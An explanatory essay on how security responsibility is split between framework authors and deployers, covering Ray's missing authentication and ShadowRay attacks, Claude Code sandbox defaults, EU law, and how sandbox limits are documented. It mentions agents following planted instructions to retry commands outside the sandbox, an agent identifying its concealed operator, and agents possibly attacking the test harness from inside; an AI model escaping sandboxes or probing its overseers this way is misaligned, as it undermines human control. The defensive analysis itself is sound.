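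Node.js' *Security* divides everything the program touches into trusted and untrusted elements. The maintainers don't trust data from a network connection or the contents of files that a program opens. If such data can make a correctly written program run a stranger's code, Node.js has a vulnerability and the maintainers will fix it. They trust the operating system, the people who run Node.js and "the code it is asked to run", which includes every package from the public registry. All of this code runs with the full rights of the person who started it.

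If a JavaScript test uses a package that steals the server's keys, Node.js has worked as designed. Its security policy lists malicious third-party modules as an example of a non-vulnerability, so the deployer has to supply the sandbox. The maintainers later added a permission system that can restrict a program's access to files, but they compare it to a seat belt for trusted code and don't guarantee that it will stop malicious code.

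Node.js's security policy is unusually clear, and it shows how much the division of responsibility can depend on documentation. If Node.js automatically loads a configuration file that the documentation doesn't mention, the maintainers treat that as a vulnerability, and they may fix it just by documenting the file. After that, they don't count any attack that involves changing the file as a vulnerability. The deployer is now responsible for protecting the file, even though the program behaves the same way as before.

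LangChain, a widely used library for building agents, divided responsibility in a similar way in its 2024 bug bounty policy. The policy excluded the library's tools, which agents use to act on files, databases and websites, because developers were responsible for understanding and securing the tools they used. Reports about code that came with a security notice were also unlikely to earn a reward. Such a notice helps deployers who read it, but it also lets a framework's author shift almost any risk to deployers by describing it, including risks they are badly placed to handle.

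### The Ray dispute

Ray is an open-source framework that spreads a program over a group of machines, called a *cluster*. Companies use it to train and run AI models, and the company Anyscale maintains it. Ray's dashboard and job service accept programs and run them on the cluster. Until November 2025, anyone who could connect to them could run programs without a password.

In November 2023, security researchers published five flaws in Ray. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, a lack of authentication tracked as CVE-2023-48022 and rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. NVD's *CVE-2023-48022 Detail* (2023), the entry in the US vulnerability database, still labels the flaw "disputed" and includes Anyscale's position that nobody should use Ray outside a strictly controlled network.

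Anyscale's *Update on Ray CVEs* (2023) places Ray's security boundary around the cluster. Ray exists to run whatever code people send it, so the company reasoned that anyone who can reach the dashboard is already inside that boundary and gains nothing from a flaw that lets them run code. Anyscale had considered adding authentication but feared that users would rely on "the facade of security" and neglect the network controls they really needed. It still accepted that reasonable people could disagree and promised to add authentication later as an extra layer.

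Ray's *Security* documentation page divides responsibility between two groups. Developers must run only trusted code and decide which workloads need to be isolated from each other. Platform providers, who supply the machines, must isolate those workloads and run Ray in a controlled network.

The assumption that only trusted people could reach the clusters was often false. In March 2024 Oligo Security reported that attackers had taken over exposed clusters, used them to mine cryptocurrency and gained access to database passwords, login keys and AI models. The earliest sign of an attack dated from 5 September 2023, before the flaw became public.

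The scale of this first wave is uncertain. Oligo wrote of thousands of compromised servers, but it told TechTarget, in *Unpatched flaw in Anyscale's Ray AI framework under attack*, that it had observed around 500 exposed addresses, each of which could represent one machine or many. Anyscale replied that none of its customers had reported related malicious activity. The clusters it hosts for customers already had authentication, so this is little evidence about other Ray users.

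Oligo, which sells security software, argued that the dispute itself had put users at risk because many scanning tools ignore disputed flaws. Google's database of open-source vulnerabilities didn't list this one. The industry experts Oligo consulted had not heard of it and didn't know that the dashboard could run jobs. Ray's guide to deployment on Kubernetes, a system for managing groups of machines, encouraged people to make the dashboard reachable from every network the machine was on. Some deployers may therefore have exposed their clusters by following Ray's instructions.

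Neil Carpenter of Orca Security, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *ShadowRay Vulnerability*, argued more narrowly that if Ray wasn't going to check who was connecting, it could at least have blocked connections from outside the local network by default. This suggestion avoids Anyscale's objection about false confidence because it builds Anyscale's own advice into the product.

Sharing responsibility for security only helps if each task is assigned to someone. Commentators often call the ShadowRay campaign a lesson in shared responsibility. R Street Institute's *Lessons Learned from the “ShadowRay” Campaign* concludes that everyone has a role to play, and recommends password managers and prompt patching. Neither would have protected an exposed cluster, which required no password and had no patch to install.

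Anyscale first responded to the attacks with a tool that checks whether a cluster's ports are open to the internet. Anyscale warned that a clean result doesn't prove a cluster is safe, because unusual network configurations can hide an open port. Deployers were still responsible for securing their clusters, though the tool made this easier.

Oligo's second report, *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025), put the number of Ray servers exposed to the internet at more than 230,000 by November 2025, up from a few thousand in the first investigation. Attackers were again taking over some of them. The count includes decoys set up by researchers, and Ray had probably gained many users in the meantime. Even so, deployers were still exposing clusters to the internet after two years of public warnings.

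Ray 2.52.0 added authentication that same month. Each cluster has a *token*, a long shared secret, and rejects requests that lack it. Saglam (2025) wrote in Anyscale's *Introducing Token-Based Authentication for Ray* that users would have to opt out, but the released version left authentication off by default. The security company VulnCheck recorded this default as a separate vulnerability with a severity of 9.3, in *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*.

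In August 2026 CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, listed another Ray flaw as one that attackers were exploiting. Saglam (2026), in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, explains that a malicious web page could run commands on a developer's laptop if Ray was running there, because a check meant to block requests from web pages was unreliable. Anyscale had fixed the flaw in version 2.52.0 and never disputed it. This is consistent with its policy, since a web page is an outsider. But the case weakens the argument that a controlled network is enough, because a developer could have kept Ray off every outside network and still been vulnerable. Saglam recommends authentication because it would have stopped the attack.

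Ray later changed its defaults. According to its documentation, version 2.59 turns on token authentication for most single-machine clusters, and version 2.61 turns it on for all clusters unless the deployer opts out.

Anyscale was right that authentication doesn't make Ray a sandbox. Anyone with the token can run any code, Ray doesn't isolate jobs from each other, and a malicious package inside an authorised job has the same access as it would without authentication. Ray's documentation still requires a controlled network. But hundreds of thousands of exposed servers are strong evidence against Anyscale's prediction that deployers would be more careful without authentication. Its case is also weaker because its hosted service had authentication while the free version did not.

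Some platform providers have taken over part of the deployer's security work. Red Hat enforces a controlled network by default in version 3.0 of its OpenShift AI platform, whereas Google Cloud advises customers who run Ray on its Kubernetes service to set network rules themselves. A developer's security responsibilities therefore depend on the platform, even with the same copy of Ray.

### Defaults as a division of responsibility

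A framework's default settings determine which deployers have to act. When Ray's authentication was off by default, every deployer had to learn about it and switch it on to be protected. It is now on by default, so only deployers who don't want it have to change the setting.

Anthropic ships Claude Code with its sandbox off, so the operating system doesn't restrict its commands until someone turns the sandbox on. Even then, if a required component is missing or the system is unsupported, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox by default. For example, if a developer turns the sandbox on and then copies their settings to a Linux laptop that lacks bubblewrap, a required component, commands on that laptop run with the developer's full rights. The `failIfUnavailable` setting makes Claude Code exit instead.

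Requiring the sandbox by default would stop some people from working at all, because some tools don't work in it and it isn't available on native Windows. They might respond by turning off every protection. Failing open is acceptable for a best-effort safeguard, since a deployer who never relied on it loses only some extra protection. But it is dangerous when a deployer has relied on the sandbox in making other decisions, such as approving commands in advance.

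Company administrators can make these decisions for individual developers. Their *managed settings* can require the sandbox, stop Claude Code from starting without it and forbid retries outside it. Claude Code then ignores any settings in a project's files that would loosen the sandbox, which matters because strangers may have written those files. Until version 2.1.285, a project's settings could re-enable unsandboxed retries even if the user had turned them off. The restrictions apply to commands the agent runs, but a developer can usually still type a command into Claude Code and have it run outside the sandbox, as in any other terminal.

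Ray has moved from failing open to failing closed. In version 2.59, if the command that starts a cluster's main machine finds no token, it gives a warning and continues without authentication. According to Ray's documentation for version 2.61, the same command stops with an error before it starts anything. Deployers with several machines therefore have to copy the token to every one of them before upgrading, or the cluster won't work.

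Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for testing AI models, has a setting that selects the sandbox for a model's commands. One option, `local`, runs them in the same file system as the test program and adds no isolation. Inspect's documentation reserves it for tests that already run inside another sandbox. Because `local` appears in the same setting as Docker, a deployer who doesn't read further could easily mistake it for a lighter kind of sandbox.

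In smolagents, Hugging Face sets a narrow default list of permitted imports, and the deployer can add to it or enter an asterisk to allow every module. Deployers know which modules a task needs, but they rarely know which ones give access to the operating system. Hugging Face can find that out more easily, though one of the 2025 vulnerabilities came from functions that its own list allowed. If smolagents showed deployers a list of modules known to be dangerous when they tried to add one, they would have that information when deciding what to allow.

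### Whether the cheapest fixer should bear the risk

For such cases, economists and lawyers have a general rule that the cost of an accident should fall on the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who could have prevented the accident at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for this rule in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). It gives that party a reason to prevent accidents whenever prevention costs less than the harm.

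The rule seems to make Anyscale, Ray's author, responsible for the missing authentication. If securing one server takes its deployer half an hour, securing 230,000 takes 115,000 hours, or about 64 years of full-time work, whereas Anyscale could write the authentication code once for everybody. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because one deployer may run many servers and deployers with several machines now have to distribute tokens even if their networks were already secure. But the gap is so large that accounting for these factors is unlikely to reverse it.

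By the same rule, the deployer is responsible for the keys on the developer's laptop, because the deployer can check in minutes which keys are there and which ones the task needs. The framework author doesn't know either. Blocking every file that looks like a key would break tasks that need one and miss keys stored in unusual places.

What each party knows also affects who is responsible. In 1972 Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the rule to ask who is best placed to compare the cost of an accident with the cost of avoiding it, and to act on the comparison. A Ray deployer could have closed an exposed port in minutes, but those who didn't know that the dashboard ran jobs had no reason to make the comparison, and their scanning tools didn't prompt them to. Anyscale knew about the flaw and controlled the code.

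One objection to making the author bear the whole risk is that deployers may stop taking care, which is essentially what Anyscale feared. Most of the jobs in the table need work from more than one party, so putting all the liability on one of them would weaken the protection. Another objection is that it would be unfair to volunteers. Someone who publishes a small package for free may be able to fix it with the least effort, but making volunteers liable to the thousands of companies that profit from their work would mostly persuade them to stop publishing. Anyscale, which sells a hosted version of Ray, has a weaker claim to this defence. European law makes a similar distinction between people who publish software as a business and those who don't.

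### The EU Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a European Union regulation on the security of hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It applies to products that companies supply on the EU market, wherever the company is based. It entered into force on 10 December 2024 and becomes fully applicable on 11 December 2027, according to TechTarget's *EU Cyber Resilience Act reporting*.

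Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, as well as severe security incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of either and a fuller notification within 72 hours. For an exploited vulnerability, a final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround being available. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) notes that the duty also covers products already on the market. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard adds that it continues after a manufacturer stops supporting a product, though manufacturers don't have to search their old products for flaws.

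The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit. This definition doesn't depend on the manufacturer's threat model. A manufacturer in Anyscale's position could still argue that the missing authentication was a design choice, but that would probably not excuse failing to report it once attackers had exploited it in customers' systems.

From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to assess their products' security risks, handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years, and check third-party components, including open-source ones. Where the risk assessment shows that they apply, the Act's technical requirements include protection against unauthorised access and a secure-by-default configuration. The only exception to the rule on defaults is for custom products whose business buyer has agreed to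 something else. A manufacturer would need a good justification for leaving authentication off by default or shipping a sandbox that fails open. No court has yet decided what "secure by default" means for an AI agent, and a manufacturer could argue that approval prompts or a classifier already meet the requirement.

Annex II of the Act lists the information that manufacturers must give users. For a coding agent, the most relevant items are:

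- the product's intended purpose, its security properties and the security environment that the manufacturer provides
- any known or foreseeable circumstance, including reasonably foreseeable misuse, that may lead to significant security risks
- the steps that users must take, at installation and afterwards, to use the product securely
- how to install security updates, and how to turn off automatic ones
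- where to report vulnerabilities, and when security support ends
- for a product that others will build into their own, what they need to know to meet the Act's requirements

Connecting a Ray dashboard to the internet is a clear example of foreseeable misuse, so a manufacturer would have to warn about it. The manufacturer would also have to meet the Act's requirement for secure defaults. The Act therefore limits how much risk a manufacturer can shift to deployers by documenting it.

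Open-source software comes under the Act only if someone supplies it as part of a commercial activity. Individual contributors have no duties under it. The Act created the role of *open-source software steward* for organisations, such as foundations, that support such software without selling it. A steward must cooperate with the authorities, write and follow a security policy that covers how the project handles vulnerabilities, and report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that it takes part in development. Authorities can't fine stewards, but they can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. On the wording of the Act, the stewards' duties begin only in December 2027, because they are in a different article from the manufacturers' reporting duty.

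One project can involve several of these roles. Ray has belonged to the PyTorch Foundation since October 2025, so the foundation may count as its steward. A company that sells a product that contains Ray is the manufacturer of that product and is responsible for Ray's security in it. A company that only uses Ray or a coding agent internally has no duties under the Act, although other EU rules may require it to manage its security risks.

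The Open Source Security Foundation warned that 66% of open-source practitioners were unaware of the Cyber Resilience Act and unready for its deadline (Muncaster, 2026, *Two-Thirds of Open Source Community Unaware of Cyber Resilience Act*).

*Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026), from the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, proposes tying the Act's dates to the availability of the technical standards that manufacturers will use to show compliance. Freshfields' guide from the end of August 2026 still gives December 2027 for full application. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation aligning AI Act cybersecurity requirement* records a related amendment, applicable since 2 August 2026, that coordinates the cybersecurity rules for AI systems with the Act.

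### The revised Product Liability Directive

Public authorities enforce the Cyber Resilience Act. The revised Product Liability Directive lets an injured person claim compensation from a manufacturer without proving negligence. They must still show that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market after that date. Older products remain under the 1985 directive.

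The new directive explicitly treats software as a product, with an exception for free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A court deciding whether software is defective must consider its cybersecurity, instructions and reasonably foreseeable use. According to the directive's preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe. Manufacturers can't exclude this liability by contract, so the "as is" clause common in software licences doesn't protect a commercial supplier from such a claim.

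Under the directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, and the manufacturer has to prove otherwise. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help an injured person win compensation. The manufacturer remains liable even if an attacker contributed to the damage by exploiting the defect, although a court can reduce the compensation if the injured person was also careless.

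Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data that they don't use for professional purposes. If a defective coding agent deletes the family photographs on a developer's laptop, the developer may have a claim. If it deletes a company's customer database or leaks its server keys, the company can't claim under the directive and has to rely on ordinary negligence law or its contract with the supplier, which the supplier usually wrote.

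## What documentation should say about limits

European law requires manufacturers to cover certain security topics for users but doesn't prescribe the wording. Google Cloud's *Isolate AI code execution with Agent Sandbox*, an installation guide, introduces Agent Sandbox as "a secure and isolated environment for executing untrusted code". A deployer can't tell from that phrase alone whether the product protects their keys, their network or other programs on the same machines, or what could make that protection fail. Readers don't expect an installation guide to open with a full threat model, but it may be the only page a busy deployer reads.

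AI Engineer's *sandboxes and execution isolation* recommends writing "enforceable claims, not a technology label", and pairs each claim with the evidence it needs. For example, a framework author who claims that code has no direct network access should be able to show a test in which a forbidden connection failed. Two products with the same label, such as "microVM" or "container", can differ greatly in what they let code access.

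### What a usable statement contains

To decide whether a protection is enough for their purpose, a deployer needs answers to nine questions:

1. *Asset.* Which files, keys, accounts or services does it protect? "Your system" is too vague, because the developer cares far more about the server keys than about temporary files.
2. *Attacker.* Does it hold only against accidents, or also against malicious packages and a model that follows planted instructions? In NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, planted instructions are the main threat to coding agents, and they can arrive in a proposed code change or a repository's history.
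3. *Mechanism.* What enforces it: an interpreter, the kernel, a virtual machine or a classifier's judgement?
4. *Assumptions.* What has to be true for it to work? The seL4 developers' list for their proofs is a good model.
5. *Paths not covered.* Which tools, helper programs and permitted connections bypass it?
6. *Weakening settings.* Which options reduce the protection, and by how much?
7. *Failure to start.* Does the framework stop, or carry on without it?
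8. *Miss rate.* If it works by judging actions, what share of harmful ones did it let through, on which test and in which version?
9. *Check.* What can the deployer run to confirm that it works on their own machine?

The first four answers state the guarantee, and the other five cover the ways an installation can fall short of it. Documentation for a classifier should give its miss rate and the test conditions. A sandbox doesn't need a miss rate because it restricts every program in the same way, without guessing which ones are harmful. Anthropic's 17% miss rate for auto mode came from testing an older version on 52 overeager actions, so a deployer who saw only the percentage could easily apply it to the wrong danger.

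### smolagents, Claude Code and Docker compared

Hugging Face warns in its tutorial for smolagents 1.13.0 (2025) that "no solution will be 100% safe". This is true of every product, so it doesn't help anyone choose between them or configure one. The same tutorial ends by promising that good practices will "ensure your agent runs safely". Anthropic says something similarly general, that "some risk will always remain", but in an essay about when to release powerful models, where users are unlikely to look for instructions.

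The table compares the tutorial with the main security pages for two other products.

| | smolagents tutorial | Claude Code sandbox page | Docker Sandboxes page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asset | "Your environment", with examples | Files and network access; warns that commands can read key files by default | The host, except what the user shares |
| Attacker | Model errors, tampered models, prompt injection, misuse of public agents | Mostly implied: a compromised agent | An agent with full control of the virtual machine |
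| Mechanism | Custom interpreter | Operating-system sandbox and proxy | MicroVM and proxy |
| Assumptions | The model is probably not tampered with | The deployer approves only trusted domains | None about flaws in the microVM software |
| Paths not covered | A few examples | A section of their own | Lists for each direction, with one omission |
| Weakening settings | Extra imports | Many, most with a warning | Direct mode, broad domains, shared skills |
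| Failure to start | Not covered | Continues unprotected unless the user changes a setting | Not covered |
| Miss rate | None | None | None |
| Check | Code samples that should fail | Commands for the agent to run | A command that lists the network rules |

Besides general caution, the smolagents tutorial offers something more useful: short programs that attempt a forbidden import, use a dangerous part of a permitted module, or loop endlessly, along with the error each should produce. A deployer can run them in a minute. They cover only dangers the developers had already thought of, and the two vulnerabilities found later in 2025 were not among them.

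Anthropic's limitations section also begins by saying generally that the sandbox is "not a complete isolation boundary", but then gives specific reasons. For example, hostile code may get past the network filter by domain fronting, and Anthropic suggests using a proxy that inspects the traffic to address this. A deployer who reads this can decide whether the danger matters for their project and what to do about it.

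That section leaves out the assumption that the operating system itself is secure. Someone who reads only the sandbox page learns that the operating system enforces the limits, but not that a kernel vulnerability could let code escape. Anthropic explains this in a separate guide to secure deployment, and recommends gVisor or a virtual machine to anyone who can't accept the risk.

Anthropic's test commands come with unusually careful instructions. One command, `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, tries to create a file in the user's home folder, which the sandbox should prevent. The user has to ask the agent to run it, because if they type it into Claude Code themselves, it usually runs outside the sandbox and succeeds, which would make a working sandbox look broken. They also have to decline if the agent offers to retry the command without the sandbox. For its separate sandbox runtime, Anthropic warns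 users not to take "a clean start as proof your settings loaded", because the program still starts with built-in rules if the usual settings file doesn't exist.

Docker instead documents its limits by listing what crosses the virtual machine's boundary in each direction. For example, the project folder, approved network access and shared skills go in, and file changes and outgoing connections come out. This format is easy to use because a deployer can go through the list and ask what an attacker could do with each item. But the list has to be complete, and Docker's leaves out the socket for the developer's SSH agent, which appears further down the page in the description of a diagram.

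Such an omission matters more when other people write guidance about the product. University of Cambridge's *docker sandboxes for agentic ai* gives developers a table of what is and isn't available inside the sandbox. The table lists host secrets "you haven't explicitly passed in" as unavailable and omits the SSH agent. This is literally correct, because Docker forwards only the agent's socket, not the key, but a developer could take it to mean that code in the sandbox can't use the key. Apart from this gap, the table is a good example of a deployer briefly telling its users what the product does for them.

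Absolute wording can also make a claim seem more informative than it is. According to Docker's *Isolation layers*, a sandbox's virtual machine can't access host resources "outside its defined boundaries". Anything it can reach is arguably inside those boundaries by definition, so a deployer learns little from the sentence without a list of the host resources it can reach. The claim also holds only if the software running the virtual machine has no exploitable flaw.

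*RecreationWorld* (2026), a paper about test environments in which agents rebuild existing apps, words its limit better. On Android, the team tried to stop agents from copying the original app by removing some secrets and deleting one copy of the app, among other precautions, but couldn't confirm that a filter blocked all outgoing traffic. The paper therefore says that these measures "reduce exposure but do not establish hard network isolation", and that an agent could in principle still recover the app from the emulator. For a different setup, where agents run with no route to the internet, it makes the stronger claim and describes a test of whether public addresses can be reached.

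The small open-source project agent-sandbox, which confines coding agents on shared research computers, uses a more elaborate format. Its *Security Policy* has a table that rates the protection against each threat as hard, partial or none, depending on which of three Linux tools does the confining. The sandbox uses the first tool available. With Landlock, the last choice, three protections are rated none that are rated hard with the other two tools, including the one that stops an agent from submitting unrestricted jobs to the cluster. Two researchers who install the same version on different machines could therefore get very different protection, which a single description of the product would hide. The policy also opens with the statement that the sandbox "comes with no guarantees", but the table partly contradicts this and is much more useful to a deployer.

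### The AI Security Institute's three axes

A short label can make environments easier to compare. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published in August 2025, classifies isolation along three axes: tooling, host and network. The examples of weaker and stronger isolation in this table illustrate the range of each axis and are not AISI's official levels.

| Axis | What it restricts | Weaker | Stronger | The test-fixing agent |
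|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Which tools the model can use, and whether it can run code | Any shell command | A few fixed tools, no code | Any shell command |
| Host | Escape from the sandbox, or damage to the machine that runs it | Container | Virtual machine | Operating-system sandbox that shares the laptop's kernel |
| Network | Contact with the internet and other outside systems | Open internet | No network | Package registry and company code server |

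Andronchik and Lokhmakov use compact codes such as "T0.H2.N2", with a letter and a number for each axis. The Institute's announcement doesn't define numbered levels, so readers need the definitions beside the code. A label in words is longer but doesn't need separate definitions. For the test-fixing agent, it could be "tooling: unrestricted shell; host: operating-system sandbox, shared kernel; network: two approved hosts".

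Rating each axis separately keeps a strength in one area from hiding a weakness in another. A virtual machine with an open internet connection protects the laptop well but does little to stop an agent from sending out the project's source code. The Institute intends its toolkit to help technical leads and senior managers agree on precautions for each test, and a label in this form lets both see which axis they are discussing. More isolation isn't always better, and AISI's later Engineering Playbook describes the aim as "matching containment to the risk of the work".

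The label leaves out who the attacker is and what the deployer has to protect. Andronchik and Lokhmakov use theirs to name a threat model in which one organisation runs code it doesn't fully trust on infrastructure it does trust. Nobody could work out this threat model from the Institute's axes, which describe restrictions on a model. The same label also covered all five products in their study, although two of them had gone more than a year without an update to their isolation software.

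The name of an isolation level can mislead readers if its exceptions aren't reported. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, runs its tests on a platform called Hawk, with isolation levels named "standard" and "strict". METR's *hardening high risk evals* explains how to let a sandbox at the strict level contact any site on the internet. Other exceptions allow the use of a graphics processor, or web searches run by the model's provider. These exceptions may be sensible for particular tests, and METR requires them to be declared in the same setting as the level, where a colleague can see them. But if someone later reports only that a test ran at the strict level, readers will think the sandbox was much more isolated than it was.

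A network label also describes which systems an agent can contact, but not what it can learn from them. AISI found that an agent in one of its sandboxes identified AISI as its operator, even though AISI had taken steps to conceal this. None of the three axes covers the framework itself. AISI's testing framework, Inspect, runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it. AISI acknowledges that agents may one day try to attack Inspect from inside the sandbox, but it has to describe this risk in prose because the label has no place for it.

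Singh and Mahmoud (2026) ask what claims about a deployed system a test in a bounded environment can support. An isolation label based on such a test often supports very few. Good behavior in a virtual machine with no network does not show how an agent would behave on a laptop that holds server keys, and the label does not indicate how well the laptop's owner has configured the sandbox.

### Placement, warnings and names

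Documenting a limit is most useful where people make the decision it affects. Anthropic states in the opening paragraph of its sandbox page that the sandbox covers only shell commands and doesn't run on native Windows. The warning that sandboxed commands can read credential files is next to the description of default read access, so readers choosing folder rules will see it, but those who skip to the limitations section near the end of the long page will miss it.

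Anthropic also warns, beside its comparison of isolation methods, that any method that allows network traffic can leak data and any method that lets the agent write to the project can damage the code. It adds that even with the strictest virtual machine, the user's prompts and the files the agent reads still go to the model's provider. Without this note, a developer who chose the strongest option might assume that their source code stays on the laptop.

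Warnings can also appear in the program itself, so that users don't have to remember the documentation. When Claude Code asks for permission to run a command outside the sandbox, the prompt is titled "Bash command (unsandboxed)". Users don't see this title if a rule or a classifier approves the command instead. A deployer can add a rule that forces a prompt whenever Claude Code retries a command outside the sandbox, even in auto mode.

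The name of a setting works as a warning that people can't skip, since anyone who uses the setting has to type or read its name. Claude Code has a `--dangerously-skip-permissions` option, which turns off approval prompts, and a setting called `enableWeakerNestedSandbox`. Other risky settings have less obvious names. `allowAppleEvents` sounds like a minor compatibility setting, but Anthropic warns that it "removes code-execution isolation" on a Mac, because commands can then start other applications outside the sandbox. `excludedCommands` refers to commands that run outside the sandbox, but the name could as easily mean commands that the agent may not run. If some dangerous settings have alarming names, users may reasonably conclude that settings with ordinary names are harmless.

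A name can convey that a setting is dangerous but not when. Skipping permission prompts is much riskier on the developer's laptop than in a disposable virtual machine with no keys. Anthropic therefore specifies in its documentation that the option should be used only inside a container, a virtual machine or the sandbox runtime. On Linux and macOS, Claude Code also will not start with the option if it is running as root, the system's most powerful account.

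The word "dangerously" also appears in `dangerouslyDisableSandbox`, where the warning reaches the agent, which sets this parameter itself when it retries a command. The name may deter a cautious model, but there is no reason to expect it to deter one that follows planted instructions. The agent-sandbox project has no equivalent parameter. Its *Security Policy* argues that an option to disable a sandbox turns it into a "speed-bump", and cites reports that agents using Anthropic's sandbox software were instructed to retry immediately without it. agent-sandbox is a competing tool, and Claude Code users can turn the retries off, but removing a dangerous option protects people who would never have read its name.

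Security limits change between versions, and some changes weaken protection. Anthropic marks many changes on its sandbox page with notes that begin "Before v2.1". According to one note, strict sandbox mode used to apply in every session to commands that users typed into Claude Code themselves, but since version 2.1.260 it applies to them only in some sessions. A user who learned the old rule and then updated would have lost a protection without changing any setting. The note is well placed for new readers, but existing users would have to reread the page to find it, so the program should also show any change that narrows a protection when the user first runs the new version.

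Documents about the same product can become inconsistent. In a survey of similar tools, agent-sandbox (2026) mentions network filters that the project added in version 0.10. Its *Security Policy* still describes the network as unrestricted, even though it discusses a change from version 0.12. Both may be accurate if the filters are optional, but a deployer can't tell from the policy. The survey does give the date it was last reviewed and advises readers to check each project's current documentation.

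### Rewriting "runs code in a secure sandbox"

Suppose the laptop runs Linux and the developer uses Claude Code with its sandbox on. They have hidden the files that contain keys, approved two hosts and blocked all others. They have also turned off retries outside the sandbox and told Claude Code to exit if the sandbox can't start. An accurate description of this installation fits in under 150 words:

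> When the agent runs a shell command, Linux stops the command from changing files outside the project and temporary folders or opening the key files you listed, even if a package or the model is hostile. This assumes no flaws in the Linux kernel, sandbox software or settings. A filter limits network connections to the package registry and the company's code server, but it checks only host names, so hostile code may still get data out. The sandbox does not cover the agent's built-in file and web tools, hooks, local MCP servers or commands listed in `excludedCommands`. Everything the agent reads goes to the model's provider. You should review edits before you run them, because they will have your full rights. The agent will not start if the sandbox cannot start. You can check the file limits by asking the agent to run `touch ~/sandbox-probe`, which should fail.

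The description treats files and network traffic differently because the evidence for them differs. The kernel enforces the file limits on every command, so the guarantee in the first sentence can cover hostile code. The network filter doesn't justify the same guarantee, because a program can misuse an approved connection. Calling both a "secure sandbox" would lead the developer to trust them equally.

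This part of the installation has no miss rate because nothing in it evaluates commands. If the developer also used auto mode, they would need to add a sentence such as "A classifier reviews some actions; an earlier version missed 17% of 52 overeager actions in a March 2026 test." The suggested check covers only file writes. A more thorough check would also have the agent try to open a hidden key file and contact a host that isn't on the list.

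Neither Anthropic nor the developer could have written the whole description alone, and it becomes false as soon as the developer approves a third host. A framework could keep it accurate by filling in details such as the approved hosts from the current settings. Claude Code already shows its resolved settings in a panel, so most of the necessary information is available, but users have to interpret it.

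### Objections to publishing limits

Documenting a product's limits gives attackers little help, because they can usually find them without it. They can install the product and test it for as long as they like, and they can read the code of open-source sandboxes such as Anthropic's. A deployer has less time and is less likely to look for the limits. A security guarantee should hold even against an attacker who has read the documentation. Cryptographers have worked on this basis since 1883, when Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key.

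Publishing exactly where a best-effort safeguard fails can help attackers. If Anthropic listed the commands that its classifier fails to block, attackers could copy them. It can instead publish the miss rate and the general type of mistake, such as reading too much into a user's request. That is enough for a deployer to decide where they also need a sandbox.

Newly discovered flaws also need different treatment from permanent limits. The agent-sandbox maintainers publish the limits of the design, but they ask people to report flaws privately and keep them confidential until a fix is available. If the maintainers can't fix a flaw promptly, they plan to document it as a known limitation, with advice on reducing the harm. Publishing the limitation gives attackers some help, but without it deployers would keep relying on a protection that the maintainers know is broken. The warning can usually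 leave out attack details. For example, "With Landlock, other programs on the machine may run commands for the agent outside the sandbox" is enough to make a deployer choose a different tool.

The complaint that disclaimers shift blame is harder to answer because it is sometimes true. Under the agent-sandbox policy, a listed known limitation no longer counts as a vulnerability unless someone finds a way to make its effects worse than described. Node.js and LangChain have had similar rules.

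Specific statements still commit the author to more than vague ones do. If Anthropic writes only that some risk remains, no breach can prove it wrong. But if it writes that sandboxed commands can't change files outside certain folders, and one does so on a sound kernel with correct settings, the sandbox is plainly at fault. A list of limits is therefore fairest when the documentation also makes definite promises about everything not on the list. It should also explain why each limit remains, so that readers can judge the reasons. The agent-sandbox maintainers do this for several of theirs. For example, they allow programs to run from memory without a file on disk because blocking this would break common machine-learning software. When the author could remove a limit by changing a default and gives no reason for keeping it, the documentation mostly serves the author.

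Long lists may go unread, and Claude Code's sandbox page alone has several thousand words, but cutting the list would leave out an item that some deployer needs. It is better to put a short statement like the one above next to the switch that turns the sandbox on, with a link to the full list, and to put the most serious limits first, as the agent-sandbox policy does. Software can also detect or prevent some problems, which leaves users with fewer to remember. Claude Code's `claude doctor` command, for example, looks for certain faulty settings, such as ambiguous network addresses and credential rules that can never take effect. Similarly, if a sandbox won't start when a component is missing, its documentation hardly needs to explain the effects of running without that component.

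## Whether readers notice and act on stated limits

An accurate statement of a sandbox's limits, placed beside the setting that enables it, protects people only if the deployer notices, understands and acts on it. Researchers have measured these steps for phone permissions, browser warnings and programming libraries. Most of this evidence predates AI agents, but it gives framework developers a fair idea of which messages people follow.

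### Android's permission lists

In 2011, Android phones listed an app's permissions on the last screen before installation, so that users could cancel if the app requested too many. In *Android Permissions*, Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012) surveyed 308 users online and watched 25 others install apps on their own phones. They did not mention security to the second group beforehand, to avoid making them more careful than usual.

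In both groups, about 17% looked at the permissions during an installation. In the observed group, 42% didn't know the permissions list existed, although it appeared on the page where they confirmed each installation.

Few people understood the list either. Only 8 of 302 survey respondents answered three multiple-choice questions about permissions correctly. An answer had to include every correct option and no wrong ones, though, and about half of all answers were at least partly right. Many people seem to have relied on the large headings. The permission to make phone calls appeared under "Services that cost you money", and 27 people thought it let an app charge their credit card, while 30 knew it allowed calls.

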